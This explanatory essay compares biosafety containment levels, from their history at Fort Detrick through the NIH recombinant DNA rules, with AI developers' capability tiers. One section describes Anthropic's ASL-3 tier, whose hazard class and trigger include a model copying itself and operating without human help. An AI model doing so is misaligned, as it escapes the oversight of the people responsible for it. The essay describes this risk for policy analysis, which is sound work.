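# Staged safety standards: when to write the rules for higher-risk tiers

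## What a graded safety standard consists of

A graded safety standard sorts hazardous work into tiers and attaches stricter safeguards to each higher tier. The best-known example is the four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, for laboratories that handle infectious microbes. Since 2023, several AI developers have written their own tiers. Whoever runs such a standard has to decide how much to write now about the next tier, while staff are still finding out whether the rules for the present one work. A university laboratory faces this decision if it studies *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that often infects the skin, at BSL-2 and expects to take up tuberculosis, which normally means BSL-3, in a few years. An AI company faces it if its present models give only unreliable help to somebody planning a biological weapon, but its next model may give better help.

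The university can look up most of the answer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, jointly publish a manual with criteria for all four levels. In the foreword to the current version, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the editors describe the manual as advisory and concede that no single document could identify every combination of risks and remedies. The AI company has no manual based on that much practice.

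### The four parts of a tier

A complete tier has four parts. The hazard class is the kind of danger the tier covers. The trigger is the test or finding that places a piece of work in the tier. The safeguards are the equipment, procedures and controls the tier requires. The pause rule sets out what must happen if work reaches the tier before those safeguards are ready.

The table shows all four for the current biosafety levels. Most of it follows UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual*. The university has no BSL-4 laboratory, so the last row relies mainly on the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, the association for biosafety professionals. The typical agents are examples from CDC training material.

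| Level | Hazard class and typical agent | Trigger | Main safeguards | Pause rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Minimal hazard: harmless strains of *E. coli* | Well-understood agent, not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice on an open bench; a sink for handwashing | Risk assessment before the project starts, as at every level |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazard: *Staphylococcus aureus* | Agent associated with human disease | Limited access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or form aerosols | At UNC-Chapel Hill, the safety office approves the laboratory's hazard plan first |
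| BSL-3 | Serious or lethal disease: *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Agent may cause such disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all work with live agents; two self-closing doors in series; air that flows inward | Staff verify and document the facility before it operates, then test it every year |
| BSL-4 | Frequently fatal disease without vaccine or treatment: Ebola and Marburg viruses | High risk of life-threatening infection through the air, or a related agent whose transmission risk is unknown | Air-supplied suits or gas-tight cabinets; airlocks; a sealed shell; dedicated ventilation; a shower on the way out | As at BSL-3, with daily inspections of containment and life support |

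The hazard class and the trigger are separate parts of the standard, so the table does not fix one level for each microbe. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, assessors set a level by weighing the risks of a particular piece of work. One microbe may therefore need BSL-2 for some procedures and BSL-3 for others, or move up when staff handle it in larger volumes or higher concentrations. Biologists grade the agents themselves on a separate scale of risk groups, RG1 to RG4. How the two scales relate is still debated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on a new biosafety policy asked in August whether risk groups remain a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether assessors should start from biosafety levels.

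Each level requires all the safeguards of the level below and adds more, so a weak practice at BSL-2 carries over into BSL-3 and BSL-4. This is probably the simplest reason to let the lower tier's rules settle before writing those for the higher tiers.

Pause rules in biosafety are mostly requirements for prior approval. NIH's current Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH money for it. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), certain categories of experiment need approval from both NIH and the institution's own biosafety committee before they begin. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that fails to comply may have its award suspended or terminated.

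The draft policy of August 2026, which would replace those Guidelines, also covers work that has no tier yet. If an emerging or novel agent has no listed risk group or containment level, a committee would have to petition NIH for a minimum level and could not approve the research until NIH authorised it.

Moving work down a tier needs permission too. At present, a local committee must get NIH's approval before it lowers containment for any project. NIH (2026) proposes to let committees decide for RG2 agents, while NIH would still decide the first request for any RG3 or RG4 agent. This would place decisions about the more dangerous agents further from the people who want to do the experiments.

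### Depth of specification

Drafters can define a future tier partly or fully. They can give it only a name, or add its trigger, then the outcome its safeguards must achieve, and finally the exact controls. For BSL-4, the name could be "a fourth level above BSL-3". The trigger could be work with untreatable, life-threatening agents that spread through the air, and the outcome could be that no microorganism escapes the laboratory. The exact controls could be air-supplied suits, airlocks, a sealed shell and a shower on exit.

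A standard that specifies only an outcome can allow more than one set of controls, as BSL-4 shows. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes two accepted designs for BSL-4 laboratories. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle every agent inside a gas-tight cabinet. In a suit laboratory, staff wear sealed suits under positive pressure, so that air flows outward if the material tears. Both designs are meant to keep microorganisms out of the environment, but a standard that listed only the cabinet would have ruled out the suit.

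The US manual mixes these degrees of detail. Jeff Potts, an NIH biosafety official, calls its contents "performance-based guidelines" in a slide presentation (Potts, in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*), a term that emphasizes outcomes. Yet the BSL-3 criteria that UNC-Chapel Hill reproduces specify details such as seamless floors and a hands-free sink near the exit. The same criteria require two pairs of gloves only "when appropriate" and make the final filter on exhaust air depend on the risk assessment. The standard has been in use for decades and still leaves some controls at its second-highest level to judgement, so a drafter who leaves gaps in a future tier is not necessarily being evasive.

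### What makes a tier mature

People who object to writing a higher tier too soon usually mean that the tiers below it are immature. To make maturity something that can be checked, a tier counts as mature here when people have operated its safeguards and recorded its failures, and the standard's writers have revised its rules in light of both.

BSL-3 staff test the facility each year and report near misses as well as accidents, and the criteria for verifying the building are updated based on operational experience.

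Recording failures is the hardest of the three to do well. The introduction to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual* summarises the main surveys of infections caught in laboratories. Pike and Sulkin identified 4,079 infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. Harding and Byers found 1,267 overt infections and 22 deaths over the following 20 years, and suggested that better equipment and training may have contributed to the apparent fall. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate, because many laboratories never reported their cases and the number of people at risk is unknown. In more than 80% of the infections reported before 1978, investigators could not identify a specific accident. A long list of failures is therefore weaker evidence if it does not show which safeguard failed.

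NIH's draft policy would improve the record of incidents. Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, and NIH would set up a national centre to analyse accidents and near misses.

A tier that is mature in this sense can still have changing rules. The sixth edition of the manual, published more than three decades after the first, added practices to BSL-1, the lowest level. ABSA International lists tying back long hair and safer handling of needles among the additions. If drafters had to wait for one tier's rules to stop changing before writing the next tier, they would never write it. Tiers also mature at different speeds. CDC notes that only a small number of BSL-4 laboratories exist worldwide, so experience with BSL-4 presumably builds up more slowly than with BSL-2.

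The complaint that a tier was "defined before lower tiers matured" can then mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in what they cost:

- **The tier was named early.** This commits nobody to much. It tells readers that the scale continues upward.
- **Its trigger was set early.** The people doing the work now know what to test for and when they must stop. If the trigger is badly chosen, they may stop for nothing or fail to stop at all.
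- **Its controls were listed early.** Builders and engineers can start at once, which matters when a safeguard has a long lead time. They may also spend years on the wrong equipment.

An outcome set early falls between the last two, since it binds people to a result but leaves the means open. In much of the disagreement about timing, one side seems to object to early controls while the other defends early triggers, and both could be right.

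### Three orders of rules and practice

Drafters can write rules ahead of practice, setting out triggers and safeguards for work that nobody has yet done, as the US Department of Defense did for the top of its computer security classes in the 1980s. This gives the people affected time to prepare. It should also make it easier to be strict, because nobody yet has a finished product waiting for permission. But the drafters are guessing about what will work.

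One way to write the rules is to collect what careful practitioners already do and make it the standard. The biosafety levels owe a lot to this method, since they drew on techniques that US Army biologists had been developing since the 1940s. Controls that come from practice have at least been tried. The drawback is the risk to people who work before the rules exist. Most of the infections that Pike and Sulkin counted happened before 1974, when the first national scheme of ascending containment levels appeared. It is impossible to say how many of them earlier rules would have prevented.

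A regulator can keep each tier closed until operators have built up a good record at the tier below. Aviation authorities used this method to extend how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. It works only if experience at the lower tier is informative about the higher one and somebody can keep operators from entering the higher tier early. These conditions do not always hold. An airline cannot start flying a longer route by accident, but an AI developer may discover only during or after training that a model has reached the next tier.

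A drafter can write some of a standard's rules before practice develops and others afterward, depending on how detailed the rules are. For example, the drafter can set the trigger for a tier in advance and specify the exact controls once practice has produced some.

### AI capability tiers

AI developers' tiers classify models by what they can do. Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that it has revised many times since. The levels were modelled loosely on biosafety levels, and the policy included all four parts of a tier. At ASL-3, the hazard class was catastrophic misuse, or early signs that a model could copy itself and operate without human help. One trigger was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks testing the ability to copy itself and operate alone. The safeguards included security good enough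 that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. Under the pause rule, Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote these rules when it judged its own models to be at ASL-2. For levels above ASL-3, it gave little more than names and a promise to define each level before reaching it.

Anthropic's reason, given in the same document, was that the highest biosafety levels cover dangerous pathogens that exist today, while the higher ASLs describe "systems that have never been built before". Nobody drafting ASL-4 in 2023 had an ASL-4 model to study, whereas a virologist drafting rules for Ebola can study the virus.

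Biology also has some hazards that don't exist yet. NIH's draft policy defines a novel agent as one "not existing in nature" and deliberately designed, possibly with the help of AI. But a biosafety officer can assign an unfamiliar microbe to an existing safety level. Under a rule that Boston University reproduces, close relatives of BSL-4 agents stay at BSL-4 until there are enough data to confirm or change the level. This works because a sealed room with filtered air can contain a virus even when little is known about it.

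In 2023 Anthropic had no such room for an unfamiliar model. It warned that complying with the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because producing affirmative evidence that a model is safe was "generally not possible today". In drafting those levels, Anthropic had no existing hazard to examine and no working version of some safeguards it would need to require.

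## How the four laboratory containment levels were drawn up, 1943 to 1984

The people who drafted the laboratory containment levels had more experience to draw on. NIH issued four levels in June 1976 for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. By then, Army scientists had been handling dangerous microbes in gas-tight cabinets for more than 20 years. But the same rules contained a second scale, for bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and nobody had yet obtained approval for any of the specially weakened strains.

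### Sealed cabinets at Fort Detrick

The US Army's biological weapons laboratories began work in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Frederick, Maryland, renamed Fort Detrick in 1956. LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* credits the first prototype of a maximum-containment cabinet to Hubert Kaempf, a soldier who made it there in 1943 under the direction of Arnold Wedum. Wedum ran the safety programme for 25 years, but by the same account he took that post only in 1944, so his part in the prototype is doubtful.

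Few workers had a cabinet in the early years, and many fell ill. *Pandora's Gamble* (2023) reports more than 145 workers with confirmed laboratory infections between 1943 and 1950, with no recorded deaths. A worker later died of inhaled anthrax.

In *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953*, Wedum (1953) described three classes of cabinet. Workers used Class 1 cabinets for pipetting infectious liquids and for autopsies on infected animals. Class 2 and Class 3 cabinets were for work that put more microbes into the air. Class 2 cabinets had to be watertight, while Class 3 cabinets had to be gas-tight, and workers reached into them through attached gloves.

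Wedum's staff also sorted whole buildings into Classes I to III, according to the agent and the kind of work. The class determined the warning sign on the door, the treatment of air and refuse, and whether engineers had to sterilise the sewage. Wedum also had a pause rule of sorts. He would let some risky operations continue if a remedy was expected soon, but he would not agree to new ones until they had adequate safeguards. He named three programmes that could not go ahead in full for this reason. By 1953, Detrick had a graded standard with all four parts of a complete tier.

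Infections that put a worker in hospital peaked at 28 in 1951, the year ventilated cabinets became common, and fell modestly to 22 in 1952. Seven more cases in the first months of 1953 don't suggest a steep decline. Comparing buildings gives stronger evidence that the safeguards worked. Everyone in Building T-430, which had the new equipment, worked with *Brucella* bacteria throughout 1952 without a case of brucellosis, a first for the site. In three buildings with little or no such equipment, infections continued with what Wedum called "monotonous regularity".

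The buildings handled different agents, though, and he thought a conscientious supervisor mattered at least as much as the apparatus. Another complication is that Detrick's safety staff in 1960 credited better experimental vaccines for a large fall in infections, according to Barbeito and Kruse in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association, Part I*.

Anthrax bacteria form spores that are very hard to kill. Detrick's experience with them convinced Wedum that only the strictest design, a completely closed cabinet, would keep such an agent off the staff and out of the environment. He knew that the cabinet's weakest point was the disinfectant bath through which staff passed objects out, because no disinfectant killed the spores quickly enough. The gloves were the next weakest point.

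In 1954 the Blickman Company installed a line of connected Class III cabinets in Detrick's Building 550, with built-in incubators, refrigerators, autoclaves and space for animals. The Army limited leaks to one hundred-millionth of a cubic centimetre of test gas per second, a standard the staff found hard to meet. They used the line until 1971 for plague, anthrax, tularemia and other agents, according to Kruse and Barbeito in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association, Part II*.

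Failures also changed the rules. At a safety conference in 1957, Robert Alg reported that five people had caught tularemia, three of them without symptoms, after somebody dropped a glass Petri dish. Alg and a colleague re-enacted the accident with 20 dishes of a test bacterium and recovered it 70 feet down a hallway. They found that spraying disinfectant on the broken glass threw more bacteria into the air, and that plastic dishes released less than glass ones when dropped. Detrick switched to plastic and told staff to clean up spills with soaked towels, which meant the top tier was maturing by the definition used earlier.

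Much of this was secret at first. The Army did not declassify Wedum's 1953 report until December 1979, three years after NIH had issued its levels, so the knowledge had to reach civilians in other ways. Fourteen people from three Army sites attended the first safety conference, in 1955, and all of them needed secret clearance. The organisers added unclassified sessions from 1957. James Sullivan, the safety director of a federal animal disease laboratory, was the first outsider to take part.

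Some of the staff later moved to civilian posts. Sullivan and two former Detrick safety specialists, Everett Hanel and Manuel Barbeito, served on the committee that prepared the National Institutes of Health's *Laboratory Safety Monograph* (1979), which expanded the 1976 supplement on physical containment.

### Surveys of laboratory infections

Outside the Army, much of the evidence on laboratory infections came from Sulkin and Pike's surveys. Their 1949 survey covered 222 viral infections, 21 of them fatal. In 1951 they published the results of a questionnaire sent to 5,000 laboratories, which found 1,342 cases, only a third of them already in the literature. They added 641 cases in 1965, and by 1976 the total had reached 3,921. The joint CDC/NIH manual, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), summarises these surveys.

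Investigators could seldom trace an infection to a specific accident. Detrick had the same difficulty, even though it promised never to punish anyone for reporting an exposure. A joint study with New York University in the 1950s found too few data to identify specific causes.

The most likely explanation was that people had inhaled unnoticed droplets. According to the National Institutes of Health, high-speed photography showed that blowing the last drop out of a pipette with moderate force produces about 15,000 droplets, most less than a hundredth of a millimetre across.

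This gave the drafters a reason to grade laboratories by how well they controlled air as well as by how carefully people worked in them. It also showed them that the most commonly reported infections were brucellosis, typhoid, tularemia, tuberculosis, hepatitis and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. When the manual later assigned agents to levels, it put hepatitis B and the typhoid group in BSL-2 and tuberculosis in BSL-3. Most of the recorded civilian failures involved agents that would later fall in the lower and middle tiers.

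### Hazard classes for microbes and tumour viruses

CDC's booklet *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, in use from 1969, was the first widely used list of disease agents ranked by danger. It sorted them into four main classes, and the 1974 edition matched the classes to increasingly strict levels of containment. The classes covered known organisms, many of which had infected people in laboratories.

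The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a part of NIH, was paying for research on viruses that cause tumours in animals, and it didn't know whether they could cause cancer in people. It nevertheless set three levels of containment, for low, moderate and high risk. In 1971 Hanel told the annual safety conference that most workers in the field thought they should not be exposed to such viruses, but that many also found the recommended cabinet too restrictive. Kruse and Barbeito recount that three years later Wedum went through 13 ways of assessing the risk and concluded that laboratory procedures endangered the experiment more than the experimenter.

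NCI was regulating a suspected hazard with safeguards that others had developed for known hazards. NIH was about to do the same for recombinant DNA.

### From a moratorium to four levels

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), scientists at a research conference voted in July 1973 to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A year later the Academy's committee published a letter that set no containment tiers but asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until the risks had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

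In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume with appropriate containment. Their summary statement graded risk as minimal, low, moderate or high, matched each grade with a level of containment, and advised against a few experiments altogether.

Turning this into rules took another 16 months. An NIH advisory committee produced a draft in the summer of 1975, and most of the critics who wrote in thought it was too lax. A new subcommittee revised it. In December the full committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

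The drafters had several existing schemes to choose from. The Guidelines note that one CDC safety document listed 31 combinations of practices, equipment and facilities. CDC's classification and the Asilomar statement each had four grades, and NCI's had three. The committee settled on four physical levels, P1 to P4, which it said approximated the grades in the other schemes. It said it did not add more because nobody could assess the dangers of recombinant DNA accurately enough to justify finer distinctions, and because laboratories could get extra gradations by pairing each physical level with one of three biological levels, which made 12 possible pairs.

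NIH's director issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976 without first completing the environmental review that federal law normally requires. He argued that the review would take months, and that hazardous organisms were more likely to escape in that time without rules than with them. He also thought that prompt action would encourage scientists outside NIH's authority to adopt the same rules.

### The physical scale, P1 to P4

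A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one, with open benches and no special engineering. Staff could pipette by mouth, although the Guidelines recommended mechanical devices. P2 banned mouth pipetting, restricted access during experiments and kept out children under 12. It required a steam steriliser in the building, and a safety cabinet or similar equipment for procedures that released a lot of droplets.

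P3 required construction work to provide a controlled entrance, inward airflow, and exhaust that could not re-enter the building. All work with open vessels had to take place in a cabinet. A laboratory without the required airflow could still do P3 experiments in a cabinet with attached gloves.

P4 required a separate building or a completely isolated part of one. Walls, floors and ceilings had to be sealed, materials came in through airlocks, and staff changed all their clothes on entering and showered every time they left. They worked in Class III cabinets and sterilised everything that came out. Most of these measures had already been used in Building 550.

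The drafters specified exact controls here and said they had left out anything optional. They could be so precise because the equipment existed and people had used it.

### The biological scale, EK1 to EK3

The second scale graded the bacterium that receives the foreign DNA (the host) together with the small molecule that carries the DNA into it (the vector). "EK" refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that biologists had been using for decades.

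EK1 meant K-12 itself, with vectors that do not easily move to other bacteria. EK2 meant a system that geneticists had weakened. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system whose weakness further tests had confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

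The EK2 requirement specified a numerical outcome but not how a geneticist should cripple the bacterium. It was also less strict than it sounds, because a 100-millilitre flask may hold 100 billion bacteria, and one in 100 million of those is still a thousand. This is one reason every experiment also needed a physical containment level.

The National Institutes of Health expected that foreign genes would usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that a new strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, which takes eight or nine days at one generation an hour. The calculation used an assumed growth rate. In the same document, the NIH gave drug resistance as an exception, because a resistance gene could help the bacterium survive.

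Researchers assigned each experiment a pair of levels based first on where the foreign DNA came from. DNA from close relatives of humans ranked as the most hazardous, partly because similar stretches of DNA recombine more readily. The table gives the usual pairs for "shotgun" experiments, in which biologists clone random fragments without knowing what is in them. The Guidelines relaxed some of these pairs for DNA from embryos or germ cells, and allowed a lower level for a fragment once researchers had purified it and shown it to be harmless.

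| Source of the DNA | Levels required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The Guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment at any level:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous agents in CDC's classification (Class 3 and above), or from tumour viruses that NCI rated as moderate risk
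- deliberately cloning genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- using recombinant DNA to make plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving a microbe resistance to a useful drug if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee approved

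So the rules barred even P4 laboratories from cloning DNA from herpes B, a monkey virus that can kill people, although Army scientists had studied the virus itself in Building 550's cabinets. The drafters trusted P4 to contain a dangerous organism they knew, but they did not think this containment justified making a new organism from it.

### What was available in June 1976

Anyone who wanted to clone random fragments of adult primate DNA had two routes, and both were closed.

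The first needed a P4 laboratory. The cabinet line in Building 550 had been idle since the Army's work there ended in 1971. In October 1976, CDC was still building its laboratory for the most dangerous viruses. Other sites had related experience, including a government laboratory on Plum Island, off New York, that had used airtight rooms for infected animals for over 20 years. It is hard to say how many facilities could have met the P4 specification, but none was open for recombinant DNA work.

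NIH refitted Building 550, a former military laboratory, to meet the P4 rules, which had themselves drawn on military practice. Work began in January 1977, according to Kruse and Barbeito. A photograph in the National Library of Medicine shows NIH's director at the opening, and the caption describes the building as the first P4 facility for recombinant DNA research.

That route also required an EK2 host, and there was none. In May 1975 the advisory committee was still reviewing a proposal to pay for building and testing weakened strains. NIH certified the first EK2 host, a strain of K-12 called χ1776, in December 1976. Until then, researchers could not clone random DNA from mice or chickens, because that also required EK2.

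The second route required an EK3 system, so it was probably never available. NIH kept a list of approved systems, and the Guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had an appendix for certified host-vector systems, but NIH seems never to have certified an EK3 system. It later relaxed the Guidelines, which removed much of the need for one.

Writing these tiers early therefore meant that an experiment could not start until the safeguards it required existed, so work paused without anyone having to order it. The definitions also gave geneticists a target to build toward. They met the EK2 target within about six months of publication, but the EK3 target seems to have produced nothing.

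### Tier by tier

In 1984 CDC and NIH published the first edition of their joint manual, which extended the four physical levels to infectious agents in general and renamed them BSL-1 to BSL-4. In the text the National Research Council reprinted, the manual's editors say the levels parallel P1 to P4 and fit the criteria for CDC's four classes. They took the manual's basic format from CDC's booklet.

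The rules for P1 and BSL-1 covered work with a long history, since biologists had worked at open benches since the 19th century. But the rules lagged behind what safety specialists knew. By 1953, Detrick had made mechanical pipetting devices compulsory and had almost eliminated accidents in which workers sucked up infectious liquid. P1 still allowed mouth pipetting 23 years later, but the reprinted manual bans it even at BSL-1.

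P2 and BSL-2 also set rules for familiar work, in this case with common disease agents in hospital and research laboratories. The surveys had recorded many infections among people doing this work. Most of the safeguards were habits that a laboratory could adopt immediately.

P3 and BSL-3 depended much more on equipment, and the most important item, the modern Class II cabinet, was new. It has an open front and a downward stream of filtered air that protects both the worker and the experiment. (Wedum's watertight Class 2 cabinet was a different design.) Detrick was testing a Class II prototype in the late 1960s, well after its staff had begun using Class III cabinets. The first national standard for Class II cabinets dates from 11 June 1976, only 12 days before the Guidelines, and certification testing started that November.

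Class II cabinets performed poorly in the field. In 1977 Robert Hackney of the University of North Carolina described a survey of 28 of them on his campus. Only three had been tested and certified since they were installed five years earlier, and 64% had leaks in the filters that clean the downward airflow. One campus is weak evidence about the whole country, but an earlier check of 47 cabinets from seven manufacturers had also found dozens of leaks.

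The top physical containment levels, P4 and BSL-4, had the longest record of deliberate engineering. People had worked in Class III cabinets for over two decades, tested them for leaks, identified the weak points and changed their procedures. In this respect the top level was more mature than the one below it, because the Army had needed to contain anthrax and plague before most civilian researchers saw any need for a good cabinet.

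That record was of limited use to a civilian drafter, because it came from a few sites with unusual discipline and medical care. By 1953, Detrick's workers were receiving ten vaccines and six skin tests. No vaccine would exist for an organism that a recombinant experiment had accidentally made dangerous.

The hypothesis is therefore mostly right. P4 came from military practice, and the biological scale, except for EK1, was written before any working example existed. EK1 was a strain already in everyday use, while EK2 and EK3 were specifications that nobody had yet met.

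The drafters borrowed proven safeguards, but the triggers that assigned an experiment to a level were untested on both scales and rested on a guess about the hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could learn from Detrick's experience how to keep a microbe inside a cabinet, but not whether a bacterium carrying mouse DNA belonged in P3 or on an open bench. NIH acknowledged this in 1976, writing that it knew of no case in which recombinant DNA technology had created a hazardous agent and that confidence in the Guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

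## How containment levels were revised after they were in use

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the Guidelines in 1976, later wrote that they clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not brought in infectious disease specialists, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic microbe.

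NIH then moved most recombinant DNA experiments to lower containment levels or removed them from its scale. Later, influenza researchers and their regulators added a grade between BSL-3 and BSL-4, and the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped using numbered levels.

### Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules

Infection specialists met in June 1977 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

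NIH took another 18 months to act on this. It had promised to revise the Guidelines often but had set no procedure for doing so, and opponents of the research focused on that gap. NIH published a complete redraft in September 1977, held a two-day hearing, consulted more experts on viruses and plant diseases, and published a second redraft in July 1978. It mailed this 136-page document to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. Fredrickson recalled that the rules were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science expanded.

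The December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those NIH considered least hazardous. Talbot thought the new amendment procedure was perhaps the most important change. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and a named official would decide after the committee had voted. NIH then amended the Guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the dates of the main steps.

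| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general; first exemptions; a procedure for amendments |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need to notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further hosts; less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

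Johnson estimated that about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so roughly that share became exempt within about five years of the first Guidelines. The true share could be lower, because some K-12 experiments stayed under the rules, or higher, because other hosts were also exempt. NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* still recommended the lowest level of physical containment for exempt laboratory work with K-12.

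In April 1981 two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival proposal from Susan Gottesman, who chaired its working group on revision. Her version kept the rules compulsory for institutions that took NIH money and kept prior review for certain experiments.

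### The polyoma experiments

The Falmouth consensus was only expert opinion, so Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned an experiment to test it. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents, and wanted to know whether a bacterium carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal with the virus. If it could, a laboratory strain that escaped into a person's gut might spread a tumour virus by a route that does not exist in nature. Polyoma was suitable because mice catch it from very small doses and people are not known to catch it.

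Opponents sued to stop the study. The court refused in March 1978, and the team did the work under P4 conditions at Fort Detrick, in the building NIH had refitted. The study was one of the first uses of P4, the strictest level, and it tested whether the experiments assigned to that level needed so much containment.

The researchers put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. In two papers in *Science* in March 1979, they reported that the mice did not become infected. They also tested purified DNA and bacterial viruses carrying polyoma genes, and some of these infected mice when injected, particularly those with two copies of the viral genome joined end to end. A third paper, in September 1979, reported that some newborn hamsters developed tumours after injections of recombinant DNA.

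NIH presented the outcome as reassuring, and on the main point it was, because live bacteria were the most likely thing to escape and they had not infected the mice. But critics also had reasonable objections. Grist, an environmental magazine, quoted the historian Susan Wright on a planning meeting at which scientists discussed the politics of the choice. One conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be politically unwise. Another called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". A test designed partly to reassure the public is weaker evidence than one designed to find the worst case, and polyoma was only one virus in one family of hosts. Grist also complained that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, which seems inconsistent with the publication of the hamster paper in *Science*.

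The dates matter more than this dispute because NIH issued its first big relaxation in December 1978, before any of the three papers had appeared. The polyoma work could have supported the later steps, from 1980 onward, but the first step rested mainly on what experts already knew about K-12. By 1983 there was much more experience to draw on, and Talbot counted over ten years of experiments and millions of cloned molecules in thousands of laboratories, with no demonstrated hazard. Nobody can say how much the precautions contributed to that record, which weakens it as evidence, but it became more convincing after 1981, when most of the work no longer required them.

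Fredrickson thought scientists facing an uncertain risk should respond with the same caution again, and he did not conclude that NIH should have waited. He regretted the form of the rules. The Americans had written a long code, while the British had set minimum rules and let a central committee develop them case by case. American researchers needed NIH's prior approval for every change to a project under way, and NIH had no discretion to make small adjustments. On this account, much of the damage came from detailed early rules with no means of amending them, and the fix was a page or two of procedure for making amendments.

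NIH is still relaxing its requirements for low-risk work. It said its draft policy of August 2026 was meant to extend the Guidelines to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. Currently, a full committee must review every experiment that needs its approval. Under the draft, one member could approve work with unmodified RG2 agents, or with modified agents of the lowest risk group, on the committee's behalf. Minor incidents at BSL-1 and BSL-2 would be reported to the institution but not to NIH. The draft would also extend the rules, which now cover only recombinant or synthetic genetic material, to ordinary disease agents, toxins and prions.

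### Enhanced BSL-3

The step from BSL-3 to BSL-4 is large, and few institutions can afford it. Some work seemed to need more containment than BSL-3 but less than BSL-4.

The 2002 text of NIH's *Appendix G. Physical Containment* already let laboratories built to the two highest levels choose among types of containment equipment, depending on how well the host organism was disabled. NIH would also consider other combinations that contained an organism equally well. "Enhanced" BSL-3 similarly added safeguards to an existing level. CDC scientists worked in a BSL-3 laboratory with extra safeguards when they reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in 2005. The joint CDC/NIH manual of 2007 listed added precautions for that virus, including respirators, a complete change of clothing, filtered exhaust air and a shower before leaving.

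The intermediate grade, BSL-3+, has never had a single definition. One laboratory may add a shower and filters, another may also sterilise its waste water, and both may use that label. The Global BioLabs project, run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 57 BSL-3+ laboratories in 28 countries in 2023.

In late 2011 an international dispute arose over this loosely defined grade. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced H5N1 bird influenza viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. Both had worked in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of the cases that WHO had confirmed by then were fatal. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

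Much of the public argument was about whether the groups should publish, but there was also a debate in journals and national agencies about what containment the work required. Michael Imperiale and Michael Hanna of the University of Michigan favoured BSL-4, the strictest level, because people had almost no immunity to H5 viruses and an escaped strain that spread easily might start a pandemic. Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist in New York, thought enhanced BSL-3 was enough because H5N1, unlike Ebola, had antiviral drugs and candidate vaccines. He also argued that requiring BSL-4 would confine the research to a handful of sites.

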